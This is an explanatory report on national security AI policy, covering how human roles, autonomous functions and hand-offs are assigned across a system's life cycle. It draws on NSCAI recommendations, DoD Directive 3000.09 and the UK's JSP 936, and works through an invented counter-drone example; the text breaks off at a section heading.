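# Policies on Human Roles and Hand-Offs in National Security AI

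## What human roles, autonomous functions and hand-offs are

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, steer drones, propose targets and shoot down incoming rockets. Policies on human roles and hand-offs are the written rules on which tasks people keep in each of these uses, which the machine performs, and when work or control passes from one to the other. They range from a line in an operator's manual to a directive that binds a whole defense department.

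Public argument about human roles, autonomous functions and hand-offs mostly concerns whether a person is "in the loop" when a weapon fires. Policy can also cover what happens much earlier and what happens afterwards. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary US body that issued its final report in March 2021, urged agencies to clarify human roles and to extend accountability over the full life of a system. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the practical recommendations. Eric Horvitz had chaired the commission's work on ethics.

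### The life cycle and the people in it

The AI life cycle is the series of stages a system goes through: design, data collection, training, testing, approval, fielding, monitoring, updating and retirement. Horvitz and colleagues use "development" for everything before deployment and "fielding" for deployment, monitoring and sustainment. Fielding in this sense lasts for years and includes updating the system.

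A hypothetical small armed drone illustrates the human roles. It patrols a coast, flies itself, recognizes boats and fires only on an order. At the design stage, the officers who write the requirements decide what the drone is for, and designers decide which tasks its software will perform and what the operator will see on the screen. During data collection, data labelers mark each boat in thousands of pictures as a ferry, a trawler or a patrol craft. Any error they make consistently will reappear in the drone's behavior. Engineers then train the recognition software on those pictures and choose how readily it should report a boat as hostile, accepting either more false alarms or more misses.

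Testers look for the conditions under which these roles, functions and hand-offs fail. Horvitz and colleagues want them to measure how well the operator and the machine perform together, and to stress the points where one component feeds another. They add that good test results may not carry over to real use, where something as simple as the light can differ. An approving official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, reported in 2023 that the US military asks for that judgment twice for some autonomous weapons, in senior reviews before formal development and before fielding.

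Once the drone is in service, a commander decides where it flies and under what rules, and an operator watches it and gives the orders. The US Department of Defense requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act with care and follow the law of war. Maintainers look after the software as well as the airframe, because a trained model can become less accurate as the boats and weather come to differ from those in its training images. When engineers update the model, operators need new training because the new version may behave in ways they have never seen.

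Horvitz and colleagues end their list of phases at "maintenance and technical refresh", but someone must also be responsible for retirement. They must decide when the drone no longer suits its task, withdraw it, and check whether other systems still depend on its model. Auditors work across all the stages. One method Horvitz and colleagues suggest is to have a second expert review a sample of past cases, assessing the human and the machine as a pair.

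Many of these people never meet, and some of them work for contractors. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) use the example of an aircraft, a system that includes its designers, manufacturers, regulators and maintainers as well as its pilots, because it cannot operate without them. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* likewise traces human responsibility in defense systems across the entire life cycle. A policy that names only the operator assigns no one responsibility for most of the decisions behind the drone's behavior.

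### Functions and systems

An autonomous function is a task that a system performs without human input at the time. The coastal drone steers itself and classifies boats on its own, but it does not fire on its own, so whether it is autonomous depends on the function. A working definition in *Systems Engineering of Autonomy*, from the US defense research center DSIAC, allows one autonomous system to contain automated functions with varying levels of decision making.

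Old weapons also combine human roles with autonomous functions. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, describes a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and computes the intercept without human involvement. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, distinguishes between defining, selecting and engaging a target. Programmers define the acoustic signature to which a naval mine responds, and the mine selects and engages the target, which makes it "two-thirds autonomous" by that count.

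This is why policy works better when it sets rules for each function. The limits on steering (keep out of this airspace, return at this fuel level) have little in common with the limits on firing, and different people test them. A single rule for the whole drone would either restrict steering unnecessarily or restrict firing too little.

A military can also change one function without changing the rest of the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. The operating procedure is therefore stricter than the engineering requires. Lawyers and diplomats already think partly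 in terms of individual functions. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), notes that both the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define an autonomous weapon by two critical functions, selecting and engaging targets, and that the Pentagon's legal categories of weapon are based on the same two.

Function-by-function rules have a weakness, though, because military software increasingly runs in chains. Horvitz and colleagues describe one in which a program that tracks and classifies objects feeds a program that ranks targets, which feeds a tool that matches weapons to targets. When each program passes its own tests, the chain can still fail because of how the programs interact. Improving one model can even make the whole chain perform worse. Function allocation, or deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, therefore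 has to leave somebody in charge of the whole chain as well as each program in it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The older vocabulary describes a person's role while a machine carries out a sequence of steps. The coastal drone's steps are to detect, identify, decide and act. The camera detects a moving object, and the software identifies it as a hostile patrol boat.

With a human in the loop, the drone then waits while the operator studies the picture and decides whether to fire. It fires only if the operator orders it to.

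With a human on the loop, the drone decides to fire and does so by itself unless the operator, who is watching, stops it.

With a human out of the loop, the drone runs through the same four steps, but nobody can intervene while it does, perhaps because it has flown beyond radio range. A person still launched the drone and set its limits beforehand.

Detection and identification are the same in all three arrangements. The difference is in the default, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes as whether the machine acts unless a person halts it or needs a positive instruction. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adds the condition that a human in the loop has enough time to evaluate each recommended action, so the arrangement suits separate decisions, such as planning a route, but is poorly suited to rapid ones.

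Real systems fit these categories less neatly. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system detects and tracks incoming rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimeter shells at them. A human operator certifies the target, so a person is formally in the loop. But the operator has very little time, and a former operator quoted in DiNapoli (2026), *The End of the Loop*, described the job as pressing a button that authorizes the weapon to do the rest. Some critics class such an operator as out of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues more broadly that the terms set no minimum quality for human involvement, so an operator who understands the situation and one who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on are equally "in" the loop. The terms also don't account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

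People also draw the boundaries in different places. The 2012 Human Rights Watch definitions, which writers on the subject still repeat, reserve "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and use force with no human input or interaction. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has applied the term to weapons that a human starts with an initial order.

### Where the terms came from and what they leave out

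The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally an engineer's control loop. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched archives for early uses of the phrase and traced them to work on naval missile fire control in the 1950s. The first clear use they found in print is in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report, though they suspect engineers had been saying something similar since the 1940s. Birmingham and Taylor, writing in 1954, treated the human operator as one component of the control system, and a troublesome one, because people adapt and this complicates the mathematics. They thought the system performed best when the operator had to do nothing more complex than act as a simple amplifier. They treated monitoring for safety as a separate role.

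"Man out of the loop" was already a catchphrase by 1963, when Joseph Shea, manager of the Apollo program, remarked on it. The earliest use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper on touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects, where it had nothing to do with supervision. By 2011, a paper on planning drone missions used it for a person who monitors progress. None of these people meant the phrases as ethical standards, which may explain why they work badly as such.

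Wilson and colleagues argue that the loop metaphor is confusing in another way. In early diagrams of remotely controlled robots, readings travel from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, which forms a closed loop that can include a person. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means passing on information. They argue that software that screens people or ranks options has no such return path, so talk of a loop suggests control that nobody has. The objection is strongest for decision support systems, which recommend or rank options and leave the act to a person, and weaker for a drone that adjusts its course toward a moving boat.

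The larger problem for policy is how much this picture leaves out. *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, a commentary in The Conversation, distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from a "firing loop", which carries them out, and observes that debate concentrates on the second. The Dutch government has argued that people can exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" around the weapon. The picture also leaves out the work that follows the shot, such as reviewing what the machine did, correcting the model and changing the limits set for it.

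One remedy is to broaden the term "human in the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, operations and governance, and James Baker argued in his 2020 book *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy it. That is true, but by this definition every system has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes between systems. Naming the job, the person and the stage is more informative.

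### The parts of a hand-off

A hand-off is a transfer of a task, information or control from machine to human or human to machine. A usable rule for a hand-off must specify what is transferred, in which direction, what triggers the transfer, and who is responsible while it happens.

Such a rule might require the coastal drone's software to send the picture to the operator when its confidence in a classification falls below a set level. The drone then circles, and the identification task passes from machine to human. Until the operator acknowledges the picture, the drone may not fire and the watch commander is responsible for it; afterward the operator is. This last provision covers the seconds after the software has stopped classifying and before the operator has started.

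Control can also pass from the operator to the machine. The Switchblade 600 is a US drone that destroys itself on its target. According to Just Security, operators flew early versions by hand for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive. If the data link failed, the drone's guidance could also keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected. The operator chooses when the drone dives but not whether the link fails, and this difference matters for responsibility.

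Horvitz and colleagues recommend that agencies define when and how each hand-off happens, in both directions, and keep checking whether the division of tasks works. They warn that people may freeze when they are unexpectedly given control, and that a machine may misread a person's intent and do something surprising. They also want agencies to assign duties during operation to specific individuals. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the commission's final report, lists as an open challenge how people and machines can recognize when to pass control to each other.

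In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors and injuring forty-eight. The collision shows what happens when the parts of a hand-off are unclear. As DiNapoli recounts it, the ship was steering in a backup manual mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally. Control shifted by accident from the helm to a neighboring console, the crew lost track of who had it, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. This transfer was between two consoles operated by sailors, not between a person and an AI, but it lacked elements listed above. The trigger was unintended, and for some minutes nobody knew who was steering. The Navy's first report blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen system had made the crew's errors more likely.

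### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what policy should require.

- Horvitz and colleagues, with the NSCAI, would have agencies define human tasks at every stage of the life cycle and write rules for each hand-off.
- The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets the required involvement vary with the weapon and its use.
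- Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would require a human decision before each use of lethal force: in DiNapoli's summary of his argument, a trained and well-informed person must have enough time to deliberate and decide, and must answer for the decision.
- General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued before the Senate in 2020 for moving from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, so that machines act at the speed the fight demands and people keep the decisions that ethics reserves for them.

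## The case for assigning human tasks at every stage

The NSCAI recommends that agencies define human roles in writing, starting before anyone builds the system. *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* first set out the recommendations in July 2020. A revised version went into the NSCAI's final report, which all fifteen commissioners approved, and Horvitz and colleagues republished the text in April 2021. The 2020 version lists the bodies that should adopt it, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Software an agency buys would have to meet the same standard as software it builds. The 2021 text calls its recommended practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling", and each agency would write its own procedures.

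### What agencies would have to write down

An agency that follows Horvitz and colleagues defines what people will do across the whole life cycle, in addition to writing hand-off rules. It weighs what people and machines each do well against the need for accountability and human judgment, and it specifies where feedback and oversight occur. It also reviews the duties of its named operators periodically, because the model matures and the staff learn.

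The list is so long for two reasons. First, people may freeze at an unexpected hand-off, because the brain needs time to take in a situation, the person may be distracted, or the hand-off may come at a bad moment. Second, automation bias makes a human in the loop a poor failsafe, though designers sometimes rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes.

If both warnings are right, safety cannot depend only on the person who approves the last step. Other people have to choose the limits and test the system with its operators beforehand, and others have to audit what happened afterward. This is the strongest argument for the Commission's approach. But Horvitz and colleagues cite no experiment for either warning, so the argument depends on research into takeover times and automation bias that they do not supply.

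They also want a record of who is accountable for buying or developing the system, running it, maintaining it, authorizing it and enforcing the rules on its use. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, they say, a military tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened from audit trails and other documents. They concede that this will make systems more expensive and that nobody has yet written standards for AI audit trails.

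This approach does not determine what a person must do when a weapon fires. The NSCAI's chapter on autonomous weapons endorses the Pentagon's flexible standard of human judgment, so an agency could assign a human task at every stage and still let software make the launch decision, but someone would have to put that choice in writing and sign it.

### How to choose a division of tasks

Horvitz and colleagues tell agencies to consider the relative strengths of people and machines but give no procedure for doing so. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have been proposing such procedures since the mid-twentieth century.

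The best-known starting point is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. A designer can use the list to assign each function of a system to whichever performs it better.

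Parts of Fitts's list are out of date. Software now finds patterns in radar returns and photographs faster than any analyst, and often more accurately, so that entry no longer favors people. Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a deeper problem in 2002, which is that giving a task to a machine creates a new task for the human. Someone has to watch the machine, and that may suit people worse than the original task did. The list also omits accountability. Even if a machine chose targets more accurately than an officer, a government might still want an officer to answer for the choice. Horvitz and colleagues improve on Fitts by treating accountability as a separate reason to give a task to a person.

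*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, which is the usual meaning of a human in the loop. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, which is one form of a human on the loop. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

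The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then asks whether it would overload the person, weaken their understanding of the situation, make them complacent, or erode skills they may need later. The designer then adjusts the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. Parasuraman and his coauthors were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than high-risk decisions.

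The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, objected to defining levels of autonomy in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on the joint work of computer and operator, and that a single label hides the differences between a system's functions. The Board recommended that programs drop the levels and state explicitly which functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer, letting that division change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

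The objection is fair against assigning a single number to a whole system, but it is weaker against the 2000 method, which already assigns a separate level to each stage. The Board adds variation over time and between ranks, which a policy also needs.

An agency should also check for risks just before it gives a decision to a machine. CNA (2021), a US defense research organization, collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and sorted them into 13 categories. The agency can go through the categories and either reduce each risk or knowingly accept it. Because the list draws on both sides, it is less likely than an in-house checklist to leave out inconvenient risks.

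### A worked example: guarding a base against drones

In an invented example, a system guards an air base on the edge of a town. A radar and radio receivers detect small drones up to 5 kilometers away, and a camera turns toward each one. Software tracks the drone and classifies it as hostile, harmless or unknown. The base can jam the drone's control link or launch a small interceptor that rams it. Most of the drones nearby are harmless. Hobbyists fly some, and the town's ambulance service uses others to carry blood.

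Assigning human tasks starts with calculating how much time people have. A typical drone flies at 25 meters per second. The software needs 20 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor has to launch before the drone comes within 1.5 kilometers. The drone covers the 3,500 meters between detection and that point in 140 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds for human judgment after classification. A drone that flies twice as fast leaves 50 seconds. If ten of the slower drones arrive together, one operator has 12 seconds for each.

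Fitts's list assigns searching and tracking to the software, since no one can stay alert while watching an empty radar screen all night. The four-stage method divides the remaining work. The software does most of the analysis but passes doubtful cases to a person. At the decision stage it suggests a single response. At the action stage it needs an order, because a wrong launch could drop burning debris on a house. Mistaken jamming does less damage, since a harmless drone that loses its link will usually land or fly home, so the base can automate jamming further when time is short. Following the Defense Science Board, the policy lets only this setting change with the situation. Once the base commander declares an attack, the software jams hostile drones by itself unless the operator vetoes it.

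The table shows the result. The machine performs the functions marked "Software" in brackets, and a person is responsible for each of those too.

| Function | Stage | Responsible post | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the system is for | Design | Requirements officer | Drones only, never crewed aircraft |
| Label recordings of drones and birds | Data collection | Data lead | Must include every drone type that flies legally in the town |
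| Set the confidence needed for "hostile" | Training | Lead engineer | No change without the test lead's signature |
| Test the software and crew together | Testing | Independent test lead | Must cover night, rain and several drones at once |
| Accept the remaining risk | Approval | Approving official | Valid for this base, this software version and one year |
| Search and track (software) | Fielding | Watch operator | Within 5 km |
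| Classify (software) | Fielding | Watch operator | Must report "unknown" below 90 percent confidence |
| Jam the control link | Fielding | Watch operator | Needs an order; in a declared attack, automatic after a 10-second veto period |
| Launch an interceptor | Fielding | Defense officer on shift | Always needs an order; only over open ground, with no crewed aircraft within 3 km |
| Check performance | Monitoring | Performance analyst | Weekly sample, plus every launch |
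| Install a new model | Updating | Software maintainer | Not until the test lead has repeated the tests and operators have retrained |
| Withdraw the system | Retirement | Program manager | Must first check which other systems use its data |
| Oversee the whole chain | All stages | Program manager until fielding, then base commander | Either may halt the system |

The tasks in several rows depend on one another. If the data lead leaves out the ambulance service's newest drone, the 90 percent threshold offers little protection, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer about something missing from its training data. Horvitz and colleagues recommend that the display warn operators when conditions differ greatly from those in training. They also want confidence figures to be well calibrated, so that about nine in ten drones the software calls hostile with 90 percent confidence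 are hostile. The test lead checks this calibration before fielding, and the performance analyst checks it afterward.

The table also shows a staffing problem. Twelve seconds for each drone is not enough for one operator to study ten pictures. The base could add a second console, buy longer-range sensors, or accept more automation for jamming. A planner who finds this problem at the design stage can still choose among these options.

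### One hand-off rule in full

The most delicate moment comes when the software cannot tell what a drone is. A complete rule for peacetime might read as follows.

- Trigger: after 20 seconds of tracking, the software's confidence in its best classification is below 90 percent, or the radar and camera disagree.
- Information passed: the camera picture, then the drone's position, speed and projected path, any crewed aircraft nearby, the seconds left before the last possible launch, and lastly the software's two best guesses with its confidence in each.
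- Time allowed: the watch operator has 10 seconds to acknowledge. If the operator does not, the alert goes to the defense officer, who also has 10 seconds. Whoever acknowledges is responsible for identifying the drone.
- Default if nobody answers: the software keeps tracking, sounds the shelter alarm and goes on calling both posts. It does not jam or launch.
- Record kept: the times of the alert, acknowledgment and decision, everything that appeared on the screen, the software version, and the names of the people on duty. The performance analyst reviews every unanswered alert.

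Operators see the picture before the software's guess because the guess could influence what they see in it. Horvitz and colleagues cite intelligence research in which the order of information alone shaped how analysts interpreted it. An operator who first reads "hostile, 70 percent" may mistake a blood container in a blurred photograph for a weapon.

The two waiting periods take at most 20 seconds, which leaves at least 100 seconds to decide about the typical drone and 30 about the fast one. Only trials with real crews, at four in the morning as well as at noon, can show whether 10 seconds is enough to acknowledge an alert and 30 enough to understand one.

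The default is the hardest part to write. A default of holding fire protects the ambulance service's drone but leaves the barracks exposed if the drone carries a bomb. This default follows the pattern of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to end it or get further input from the operator. A base in a war zone might reasonably choose the opposite default for its jammer. In either case, a named officer will have chosen the default in advance, rather than a programmer who needed to fill an empty field.

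The rule needs a counterpart for returning control to the software. Suppose the operator recognizes the drone, marks it "friendly" and gives the track back to the software. The operator means only this drone on this flight, but the software might apply the mark to every drone of the same model, which an attacker could buy in a shop. That would be a small instance of a machine misreading a person's intent, which Horvitz and colleagues name as the other danger in a hand-off. Under the return rule, a "friendly" mark should therefore cover one track and expire when the drone lands or leaves the area, and the screen should show the operator these limits before the software resumes.

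### What defense ministries have adopted

Britain has made much of this approach binding. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to all defense projects that include AI, from office software to weapons. Each project must analyze how its system divides functions between people and AI in every mode of operation. The analysis must show that there is no "accountability gap", meaning that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Projects must also define the operating context and set bounds on the system's behavior, and the directive mentions limits of place, time and function, similar to those in the last column of the counter-drone table. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until the appropriate level of authority has reviewed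 it.

JSP 936 also requires every major organization in the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and by 2025 each had done so, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from development to operational use, the outgoing officer must make sure that the receiving organization has its accountability arrangements in place, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk. Horvitz and colleagues pay little attention to this hand-off between organizations. In the counter-drone example, the rule would apply when responsibility for the whole chain moves from the program manager to the base commander.

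The directive says it cannot prescribe the roles below the senior officers because its organizations differ too much, so it leaves those officers to create suitable ones. An expert's check on AI output in risky decisions is a "should", which the directive defines as good practice, rather than a "must", which is compulsory. The chapter on human/AI teams calls for training in situations that force a crew back to other ways of working, but it sets no time limits or defaults for a hand-off. The cover note describes the whole document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A British project could therefore comply with JSP 936 without having a rule like the one above.

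The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit is even less demanding, because it helps teams think about human roles but does not require them to assign any. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published it in November 2023 to help project teams apply the department's ethical principles for AI. The toolkit guides teams through questions and worksheets in stages, from laying foundations to continuous monitoring for problems after fielding. This life-cycle approach resembles the Commission's. The toolkit also builds on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology.

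A newer document does assign a human task in software development, where human roles have been changing quickly. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on September 8, 2026. It encourages the use of AI to write software but requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI writes or modifies, and must treat it as "unverified input". Harper (2026) observed in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the wording suggests personnel could be held to account if things go badly.

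Suppose an AI coding tool rewrites the part of the counter-drone software that blocks a launch when a crewed aircraft is near. The instruction requires a person to approve that change. If the tool only changes the color of the map, this rule does not apply, though the code must still go through much the same review and security testing as human-written code. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, which would help an investigator trace a fault to its source. The instruction covers software in acquisition or operational use and exempts early research and prototypes until they reach that point.

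This applies the Commission's principle well before anyone fires a weapon, but it also runs into the Commission's own warning. The Pentagon's software guide on Code.mil notes that generative AI shifts developers "from creators to reviewers". A reviewer who approves a machine's output all day is in much the same position as an operator who spends a shift confirming a machine's targets. The instruction calls for training on the vulnerabilities that AI tools tend to introduce, which should help. It requires human review but does not yet assign that task to a post, and each part of the department decides who reviews what. Its paragraph on AI also doesn't limit how much code one person may approve in a day.

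### Does spreading duties leave nobody responsible?

Critics of the approach fear that a long list of posts will leave no one responsible. Suppose the counter-drone system shoots down an ambulance drone carrying blood. The data lead had recordings of every drone type flying in the town at the time, but the ambulance service bought a new model a month later. The lead engineer set the threshold according to the rules, and the test lead ran every test on the list. The software classified the new drone as hostile with 93 percent confidence. The defense officer saw a dark shape with a container under it and gave the order within the limits. Everyone did the job in their row of the table.

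*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief on AI in targeting, argues that agency itself is distributed when people and networked systems in many places jointly shape a decision. It argues that this raises basic operational, ethical and legal difficulties, which should not be treated as straightforward problems to solve. On this view, a table of posts may make the process look more orderly than it is.

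JSP 936 addresses this worry with two requirements. It recognises that responsibilities are distributed across design and use, and requires the chain of governance to identify a person responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. It also requires a statement of who is ultimately responsible and accountable for the system's use in every agreed context. If the context changes, the ministry must re-examine both the form of human control and the lines of responsibility. Horvitz and colleagues add a record from which the government can tell who was responsible and when.

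Under these rules, the base commander is responsible in the ambulance drone case. The new model changed the context of use, and the commander, who oversees the whole chain after fielding, had a duty to notice the change or appoint someone who would. That is a better result than blaming the officer who gave the order, and much better than blaming nobody. It depends entirely on the last row of the table, because a list of narrow duties with no one overseeing them would have deserved the criticism.

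The objection still has some force. Assigning someone a post can make them answerable for a failure they had no practical way to foresee, and a commander who moves on every two years may never learn how the classifier works. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that accountability is hard to preserve and ask for mechanisms to enforce it, including audits, channels for staff to raise concerns, and an appeal for anyone found at fault. People in accountable posts also need time and authority before they can do much good. The NSCAI wanted a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and each armed service. When it reported in 2021, only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead, and people elsewhere mostly did the work as part-time volunteers.

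### The people between developers and commanders

Horvitz and colleagues discuss accountability for end users, developers, testers and the organizations that employ AI. They do not mention the people who install a system in an organization that already has its own equipment, habits and chain of command. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call these people integrators and argue that research and policy overlook them. They write about AI that advises political and military leaders on whether to go to war, but much of their argument also applies lower in the hierarchy.

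An integrator has to explain to developers how the system will be used and to users what its output means. Each group may know very little about the other's work. Integrators who do this well go unnoticed, and when something goes wrong, people look for a design fault or a user error and overlook how the two sides were connected. Müller and colleagues find the same omission in the summary of NATO's AI strategy, which covers developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. Britain's guidance for AI practitioners has a similar gap. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it sorts roles into business, technical and user groups, with no separate category for someone who works between the technical and user groups.

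Müller and colleagues use the Battle of Midway to illustrate the harm that poor integration can do. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" stood for Midway. The Americans broadcast a false message that the island was short of water, and a Japanese signal soon reported that "AF" was short of water. Müller and colleagues point out that users can defeat a mathematically sound cipher by repeating a codeword. They argue that better integration would have given the users better training and procedures. But the episode could equally well be described as a lapse of signals discipline, and the Japanese navy had no integrator post. The example shows that failures occur where people interact with a technical system, but it is weaker evidence that a distinct profession would prevent them.

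The argument about power is more persuasive. Integrators of advisory systems may keep quiet about a fault because they work for ministers and generals, who can overrule them and, if they are outside consultants, dismiss them. Müller and colleagues add that such systems have so few users, and those users change office so often, that ordinary testing of the interface yields little. A base with dozens of operators can avoid the testing problem by rehearsing every week, but a contractor's engineer may still hesitate to tell the base commander that the new system is not ready.

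Müller and colleagues propose mostly institutional remedies: mandatory induction training for integrators, structured discussions between integrators and users at installation and during later maintenance, and minimum standards with clear rules of accountability. They also want contracts that reflect how safety-critical the work is. They have not tested these measures, but the measures are cheap compared with the systems concerned.

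The counter-drone table has the same omission. Between the test lead and the approving official, it makes nobody responsible for connecting the software to the base's radar, radios and command network. Suppose the developers trained the tracker on a radar that reports every second, but the base's radar reports every four seconds. The tracker may lose a drone that turns sharply, and neither the developers' tests nor the operator's training would reveal why. The table needs a row for an integration lead, who checks every connection before approval and after each update, and who may delay fielding until the connections work. The integration lead should report to the approving official rather than the base commander, who is most eager to have the system running and could pressure the lead not to delay it.

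## The case for fitting human judgment to the system

The NSCAI would have every agency write down who does what, but it left open how much say a person must have in firing a weapon. It deferred on that point to Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, almost a decade before the NSCAI's report, and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not fix the level. A weapon's developers, and in some cases three of the department's most senior officials, must decide what is appropriate for that weapon and its use.

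### The three categories of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. The last column of the table gives the nearest term from the loop vocabulary.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator does after activation | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a "specific target group" | Keeps the decision on what to attack; the weapon may track, home in and time its shot | In the loop |
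| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing further | Out of the loop |

Formally, an operator-supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon. The 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 definition, which FAS, a US science-policy group, quoted at the time, used "human operator" instead. The meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

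The semi-autonomous category is wider than its name suggests. Such a weapon may search for possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones the operator has chosen. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch, like the air-to-air missile described earlier. For these, the directive relies on crew procedures that must make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Human judgment then depends on where and when the pilot fires, because the missile cannot check whether it has found the aircraft the pilot meant.

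The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets unaided, and semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only what an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission but reportedly waits for the operator's decision to attack, fits both definitions. The directive settles such cases by intention, exempting a weapon from the strictest review if no one intends it to act as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A written procedure or a software setting can therefore determine a weapon's category.

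### Limits, screens and training

Every weapon in these categories must undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an engagement within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The directive sets no numerical limits on time or area, since these depend on what the commander intends.

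Suppose the Navy builds an autonomous version of the coastal drone. A commander sends it to attack hostile patrol boats inside a 10-kilometer square for 40 minutes. Within those limits, it may pick a boat and fire without anyone watching. After that, it must stop or request permission to continue, even if its software identifies a patrol boat with high confidence.

The 2012 directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from responding to lost communications by choosing targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. The weapon's category and limits now determine what it may do when the link drops. A semi-autonomous drone may finish its attack on the boat its operator chose but may not look for another, while the autonomous drone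 may keep choosing targets. That ability is much of the reason for building an autonomous drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives operations with degraded or denied communications as the expected benefit of such weapons. If the autonomous drone reaches a limit while the link is down, it has to stop because it cannot consult an operator.

The directive also requires the operator's screen and controls to be readily understandable to a trained operator and to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does. They must report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cover about half of what a hand-off rule needs, since they let an operator see and change how the work is divided. But the directive sets no minimum time for taking over and does not assign responsibility during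 the change.

The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise the required judgment and follow the law of war. They must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy interferes with it.

In the glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

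### Senior review and its exemptions

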